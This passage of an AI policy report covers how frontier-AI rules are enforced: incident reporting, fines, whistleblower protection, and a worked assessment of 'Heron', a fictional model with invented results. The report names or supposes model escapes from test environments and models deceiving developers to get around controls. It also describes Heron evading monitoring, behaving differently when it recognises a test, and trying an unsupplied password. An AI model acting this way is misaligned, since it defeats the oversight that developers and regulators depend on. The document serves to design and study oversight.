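More inspectors would have prevented only some of these failures. A simple test for which ones is whether a well-staffed regulator could have acted under the existing rules.

| Failure | Could a well-staffed regulator have acted? | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian departments had possibly never heard of the directive | Yes, by contacting them | Weak enforcement |
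| A Canadian department wrongly decides in private that its system is out of scope | Only if it learned of the decision | Weak duty |
| A New York employer has no audit for a tool that the law clearly covers | Yes | Weak enforcement |
| A New York employer publishes a large disparity and keeps using the tool | Not under this law | Weak duty |
| Platforms rate their risks on scales of their own | No, since the DSA sets no scale | Weak duty |
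| Meta reports scam ads four times without reducing the risk much | Yes, and sooner | Weak enforcement |

Frontier developers are few and well known, so regulators should be able to find them easily and avoid the worst of New York's enforcement problems. The duties could still be as weak as New York's, because developers choose most of their own tests and thresholds. More inspectors wouldn't fix this, since a regulator can't penalise a developer for failing a test that no rule required.

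### Incident reports as a check on the assessment

An incident can show that an assessment was wrong. Suppose a developer estimates that its model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each month of escaping from a test environment. If that estimate is right, the chance of an escape within the first ten months is about 1%. If the model does escape in that time, the developer was either very unlucky or wrong about the risk.

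According to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, when the FRONTIER Act's sponsors introduced it in July 2026, one of them, Erin Houchin, said that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week.

The bill would require developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them;
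- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of the model;
- outside a test designed to provoke it, the model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, points out that three of the four require no actual harm. This makes the reports a more useful check, because the regulator can discover a bad assessment before anyone gets hurt. The commentary also interprets the bill as covering every escape from a test environment, but that is less certain because the bill doesn't define "loss of control". A developer whose staff stopped an escaped agent within ten minutes might argue that they never lost control of it. The Commerce Department should settle this with examples.

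| Rule | Normal deadline for reporting | Urgent cases |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force | 15 days after discovery | 24 hours, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| FRONTIER Act, proposed | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe an incident occurred | 24 hours, to the police or a similar agency, on the same condition |
| AI Incident Reporting Act, proposed | 7 days after discovery | The Commerce Department tells Congress within 48 hours |

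The first row uses CounselStack's copy of the statute, and the last uses the trade publication PYMNTS's description of a separate bill from Representative Nathaniel Moran. Fifteen days is long enough for an AI agent to repeat the same break-in at many companies before the state hears about the first. A report filed within 72 hours will contain mistakes, but the FRONTIER Act lets developers amend it.

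Under the bill, developers must report the date of the incident, why it qualifies, and whether it involved internal use. They should also have to report which safeguard failed and what they wrote about this danger in their last assessment. If they described the safeguard as robust in that assessment, they should have to retest every other model that relies on it. The department could order very large developers to do an extra assessment after an incident.

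Members of the public could report incidents too. The department would have to review every report from a developer but could ignore the others. This seems unwise, since the victim of a break-in may notice it before the developer does.

### Fines and false statements

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that broke the reporting rules, or a large developer that broke its own published framework, could owe up to $1 million per violation per day. A transparency report 30 days late could cost up to $30 million under the bill. That would hurt a small laboratory but might not deter a company that expected to earn $300 million by releasing a model a month early. California's limit is $1 million per violation. The EU can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the limit would be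 €600 million.

The bill treats false statements unevenly. A developer may not knowingly mislead readers of a transparency report, though the bill excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith. This clause doesn't cover incident reports or the quarterly summaries of risks from internal use. General criminal law already forbids lying to federal officials, but prosecutors would have to prove intent. The bill is stricter about the report that a very large developer must send the Commerce Department after each verifier's assessment. Any material misrepresentation or omission in that report could bring a fine, and the bill doesn't expressly require that the developer knew about it. Congress could extend the stricter rule to facts that a developer can easily check, such as the number of test attempts, and keep the good-faith exception for forecasts.

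State attorneys general could also sue for these fines if they had opted in to receive reports. This is a useful safeguard if the federal government doesn't want to act. However, a federal lawsuit over the same violations would put a state's case on hold, even if the state could have moved faster.

### Employees who know about a problem

Employees who ran a failed test will know if the developer left it out of its report, though outsiders may never learn of it. California's law bars retaliation against employees who work on severe risks and report a danger, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The EU's general whistleblower protection law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

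The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists no whistleblower protection in the FRONTIER Act as introduced. An employee could presumably use the confidential channel for the public, but the bill would not stop the company from firing them for it. The bill would bar states from imposing new duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. That list does not include whistleblower rules, so California's would probably survive, but employees elsewhere might have nothing similar.

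A federal rule should protect employees as well as the contractors and outside evaluators who run many of the tests. It should also cover reports that an assessment is false or incomplete, even if no disaster is imminent. A tester who knows that a report omits a failed biosecurity test should be protected without having to prove that an attack is likely.

### The AI Office's first months

The EU's AI Office gained enforcement powers in August 2026. No fine under them is publicly known after four months, which is unsurprising. The office has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, but more than 30 of its first requests for information concerned missing summaries of training data. As with the fine on X, the regulator began with duties whose breach is easy to see. This is a sensible start, but it could leave checks on the quality of risk assessments until last. The office can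 reduce that danger by turning parts of the assessment into facts it can check quickly, such as whether the developer tested the version it released, gave outside evaluators the promised access and reported every attempt.

The office should also set deadlines for its reviews. It could tell a developer within 30 days whether a Model Report was complete, and within 90 days whether the evidence supported the developer's conclusions. A fine might still take two years, but the developer would know what to correct before it released its next model.

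## A worked assessment of a fictional frontier model

Heron is a fictional AI model built by a fictional company, Calder Labs. Calder used 3 × 10^26 operations to train Heron, three times the threshold in US frontier laws and 30 times the EU's. Over the past 36 months, the company has earned $9 billion and spent $14 billion on AI development. That would put it in the top tier of the FRONTIER Act, which is still a bill.

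It is 3 March 2027, and Calder plans to release Heron to the public in 90 days, on 1 June. Its own staff will use the model for the six weeks before the release. The example also needs an invented US regulator that can publish danger thresholds, assign outside verifiers and hold back a model. The thresholds and test results are invented too.

Calder divides the work much as the EU code of practice suggests. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an executive who runs research or products should be responsible for the risks, and an executive without such a role should monitor them. At Calder, the head of product is responsible for Heron's risks and wants to keep the June date. The chief risk officer, who is not responsible for any product, runs the assessment. The board's risk committee decides on release, and the head of internal audit checks that the committee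 saw every result. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, describes a similar separation between testers and decision-makers, which protects the testers from project pressure.

### The calendar

| Date in 2027 | Step | Who is responsible | Does current law require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Open a file on Heron and notify the regulators | Head of product | EU: yes, notice to the Commission. US notice: new |
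| 5 March | Set provisional risk tiers | Chief risk officer | EU: yes, but each company writes its own. Published tiers: new |
| 8 March–2 April | Run the company's tests | Chief risk officer | EU: yes |
| 5–16 April | Repeat some of the tests | Outside verifier | EU: outside testing, with exceptions. Assignment by a regulator: new |
| 19 April | Decide on internal use | Risk committee | A separate decision with outside results: new |
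| 30 April | Send the draft report to the regulator and verifier | Chief risk officer | New |
| 3–14 May | Test the added safeguards | Outside verifier | EU: yes, though the company may run these tests |
| 25–27 May | Decide on release | Risk committee, then the regulator | EU: the company's decision. Regulator's approval: new |
| 1 June | Release Heron and publish the report | Head of product | California and New York: yes. EU: report to the AI Office |
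| 22 June | Check whether a new tool is a substantial modification | Chief risk officer | EU and California: yes. A fixed numerical test: new |
| By 1 December | Send a regular update | Chief risk officer | EU: yes, every six months |

"EU: yes" means that the AI Act or its voluntary code of practice requires the step.

### Opening the file and setting the tiers

The assessment is triggered because Heron passed a fixed number of training operations and staff are about to use it. The first trigger comes from the frontier laws. The second is new, and guards against an agent doing damage inside or outside the company before any release-day report is due. The regulator also gives Heron a permanent number, as researchers recommended for public registers, so that readers can tell which reports describe the same model.

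The chief risk officer then looks up the regulator's tiers. As in Canada's directive, each tier comes with duties known in advance, so Calder can't decide after a bad result that the result doesn't matter. Heron starts in the second tier for every severe risk and moves down to the first only if tests justify it. This reverses Canada's instruction to give unknown answers the lowest score, so Calder gains nothing by skipping a test.

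### Four weeks of tests

Calder allows 20 working days for its own tests, the minimum considered appropriate for most risks and methods under the EU code. According to the Frontier Model Forum, automated comparisons with older models take days. Testing a model near a threshold for one particular dangerous skill takes between a few days and a couple of weeks, or longer if the first results look worrying. Four weeks is therefore workable but not generous. It would rarely be enough for a full simulation in which volunteers attempt a harmless version of an attack with and without the model. The Forum suggests running those simulations periodically instead of for every release.

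Before the first test, the team writes down the tasks, the number of attempts and the scoring rules. This prevents the team from changing the pass mark after seeing the score, and some developers already do it. The team may still correct a faulty test, but it has to record the change.

Calder also asks hospital IT staff to help write the cyberattack scenarios, and housing advisers to choose documents the model might misread. This follows San José's example of consulting people about something specific. Without this help, Calder's engineers would probably test only the mistakes they had thought of themselves.

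The verifier then repeats a random tenth of Calder's 60 tests, plus any with a result close to a threshold. The idea of a licensed verifier comes from the FRONTIER Act, but here the regulator assigns the verifier for three years, so Calder can't replace it after a bad report the way X replaced its auditor. Lending Heron to the verifier would not count as deployment under the bill, so the public report isn't due yet.

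### One high result and three low ones

In Calder's cyber test, Heron breaks into a standard simulated network in 4 of 20 attempts. The second tier starts at 5 successes, so Calder provisionally moves Heron down to the first tier.

The verifier repeats the test because the result is so close. With Calder's limit of 10 million tokens per attempt, Heron succeeds 3 times out of 20, which is consistent with the company's figure. With 100 million tokens, it succeeds 11 times. Under the EU code, testers should match what the relevant attackers could get out of the model. A well-funded criminal group could afford the larger limit, so the higher result counts.

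| Severe risk | Heron's result | Second tier starts at | Result as a share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 11 of 20 break-ins | 5 of 20 | 220% |
| Biological weapons | Solves 4 of 40 laboratory problems | 20 of 40 | 20% |
| Loss of control | Evades monitoring in 1.4% of runs | 5% | 28% |
| Harmful manipulation | Persuades 3.2 percentage points more readers than a leaflet does | 10 points | 32% |
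| Average | | | 75% |

A regulator that averaged these results would put Heron a quarter below the danger threshold and approve it. The average would reach 100% only if Heron broke into the network in 16 of 20 attempts. Calder deserves some credit for the low biology score because it removed most virology from the training data, but that doesn't protect network owners from being hacked.

Under the single-threshold rule, the highest tier for any one risk determines Calder's duties. Heron is in the second tier, so Calder has to protect the weights better, add safeguards against hacking and wait for the regulator's explicit approval.

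Calder trains Heron to refuse to help with attacks, filters its answers and reserves some security functions for vetted firms. In May, the verifier makes 60 attempts to get past these safeguards and completes a break-in once. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true rate could be as high as 9%, just within the regulator's limit of 10%.

### Six weeks of internal use

The verifier's cyber result arrives on 19 April, a day before 240 engineers are due to start using Heron. With the 2026 break-ins by AI agents in mind, the risk committee lets them begin, but only on a network with no route to the internet.

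California normally collects summaries of internal risks every quarter, and New York will require quarterly assessments of catastrophic risk, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. Either filing could reach the state after Heron's six weeks had ended.

The engineers give Heron 42,000 tasks. In three of them, it tries a password that nobody gave it, and the network blocks each attempt. Calder has to include these attempts in its report even though they caused no harm.

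### The draft and the decision

Calder sends its draft to the regulator and the verifier at the same time. This adapts the FRONTIER Act's rule for verifiers' reports and prevents Calder from negotiating the wording with the verifier before an official has seen it. Calder adds the results of the May tests as soon as they are ready.

The regulator has about a month to respond. The American AI Security Act, a House bill introduced in November 2026, would give the National Security Agency (NSA) 30 days to review a model before release, with a possible 30-day extension. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that the developer could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. Calder can't, because Heron is above a danger threshold, so an understaffed regulator can't approve it just by missing the deadline. Federal review before release is currently voluntary,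 and the June 2026 executive order that provides for it expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing.

The risk committee votes for release on 25 May, and the regulator approves it two days later on condition that the weights stay on Calder's servers. The EU code leaves the release decision to the company, but here the regulator has to agree too, because Calder earns money only if the model is released.

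### Heron's public report

Calder publishes the report on 1 June, the day of release. California already requires most of the basic facts, which the law firm ZwillGen lists. Illinois won't require such reports until 2028, but its ban on material misrepresentations about catastrophic risk takes effect in January 2027, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026). A false entry could therefore violate Illinois law before the state requires any report.

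| Field | Sample entry | Does current law require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Model and contact | Heron 1.0, model number 2027-014; contact form on Calder's website | California: contact. Permanent number: new |
| Release | 1 June 2027; available only on Calder's servers | California: date |
| Languages and outputs | 38 languages; text, code and images | California |
| Uses and restrictions | General assistance and programming; no attacks on systems without the owner's permission | California |
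| Internal use | 20 April–31 May; 240 staff; 42,000 tasks; 3 blocked attempts to use a password nobody had supplied | New as a public field |
| Cyberattacks, safeguards off | Second tier; 11 of 20 break-ins (plausible range 32–77%); 100 million tokens per attempt; tested by the verifier | California: summary. EU: details to the AI Office |
| Cyberattacks, safeguards on | 1 of 60 break-ins (plausible range 0–9%) | EU: to the AI Office |
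| Other severe risks | First tier for biological weapons, loss of control and manipulation; results attached | California: summary. EU: details to the AI Office |
| Ordinary errors | Misread 12 of 1,000 typed payslips and 85 of 1,000 handwritten rent receipts | New |
| Stated uncertainty | Heron seemed to recognise the loss-of-control test in 150 of 500 runs. All 5 failures came in the other 350, so we report 1.4% instead of 1%. We don't know whether it would behave worse in real use. | EU: in part, to the AI Office |
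| Redaction | Two paragraphs withheld for cybersecurity. They contain the instructions that defeated a safeguard, which an attacker could copy. The regulator has the full text. We will review this redaction on 1 September. | California: justification. Full copy to a US regulator: new |
| Consultation | Hospital IT staff asked for a test involving backup systems, which we added. Housing advisers asked us to block handwritten receipts; we added a warning, because many tenants have no other proof of payment. | New as a public field |
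| Reasons for release | Safeguards keep break-ins below the 10% limit; other severe risks are in the first tier | EU: to the AI Office |
| What would change our minds | New tools, a way around the safeguards, or a serious incident | EU: to the AI Office |
| Decision | Risk committee, 25 May; regulator, 27 May | EU: company's decision. Regulator's approval: new |
| Next update | By 1 December, or before any substantial modification | EU |

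Readers who suspect that Calder has redacted more than a method of attack need an official who can check. The FRONTIER Act has a useful procedure for this, but it covers only verifiers' reports. Federal or participating state officials could challenge a redaction as too broad, and the Commerce Department would have 30 days to review the redaction.

Under the EU code, the AI Office also receives at least five randomly chosen records from each relevant test. An official could use them to see whether Heron's failed break-ins stopped at the first login page or one step short of the company's files, which the score alone doesn't show.

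Our welfare agency can use the report too. Given the error rate for handwritten receipts, it should have a caseworker check those by hand.

### A new tool three weeks later

By 22 June, Calder's product team has finished a feature that lets Heron run commands on a customer's servers and connect from there to other machines. The feature needed no further training, so Heron's training compute is still 3 × 10^26 operations. The head of product regards the feature as a convenience and wants to switch it on that day.

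The regulator uses a two-step test to decide whether a modification is substantial. If a change gives a model new tools, new permissions or a new group of users, the developer has to rerun the relevant safety tests before launch. The change is substantial if any result crosses a published limit or is more than five percentage points worse than in the last full assessment. This replaces the FRONTIER Act's circular definition with numbers, so the decision doesn't depend on the head of product's opinion.

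With the new tool, testers get past Heron's safeguards in 9 of 60 attempts (15%), up from 1 of 60 (just under 2%). The new rate is above the 10% limit, and either that or the increase of about 13 points is enough to make the change substantial, so Calder holds the feature back. A week earlier, Calder had made Heron's answers shorter. That change involved no new tools, permissions or users, so Calder only recorded it in the log.

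The EU code would probably also have stopped the launch. It lists access to additional tools as a change that can undermine a Model Report, and requires the developer to finish the new assessment before making such a change available. But under the code, Calder would judge for itself whether the tool had changed Heron "materially".

The new assessment covers only cyberattacks and loss of control, because the tool doesn't affect the other two risks. The code likewise lets developers keep the parts of an earlier assessment that are still valid. During another 20 working days of tests, Calder changes the tool so that a customer has to approve each connection to another machine. The verifier then gets through in 2 of 100 attempts, which puts the true rate at no more than about 7%. The regulator approves the change on 2 August, and the feature launches the next day, six weeks late.

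The American AI Security Act would require a new NSA review after a substantial modification, again lasting 30 days with a possible extension. That might be reasonable for this tool. But if every new tool restarted the full review, developers would have a reason to describe their changes as minor or save them for one large release. Reviewing only the affected risks makes it easier for Calder to admit that a change matters.

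Calder publishes the revised report alongside the feature on 3 August. It keeps the June figures beside the new ones and explains what changed, so that the earlier evidence doesn't disappear as it did from some American AI inventories. The next regular update to the AI Office is due by 3 February 2028, unless another change comes first.
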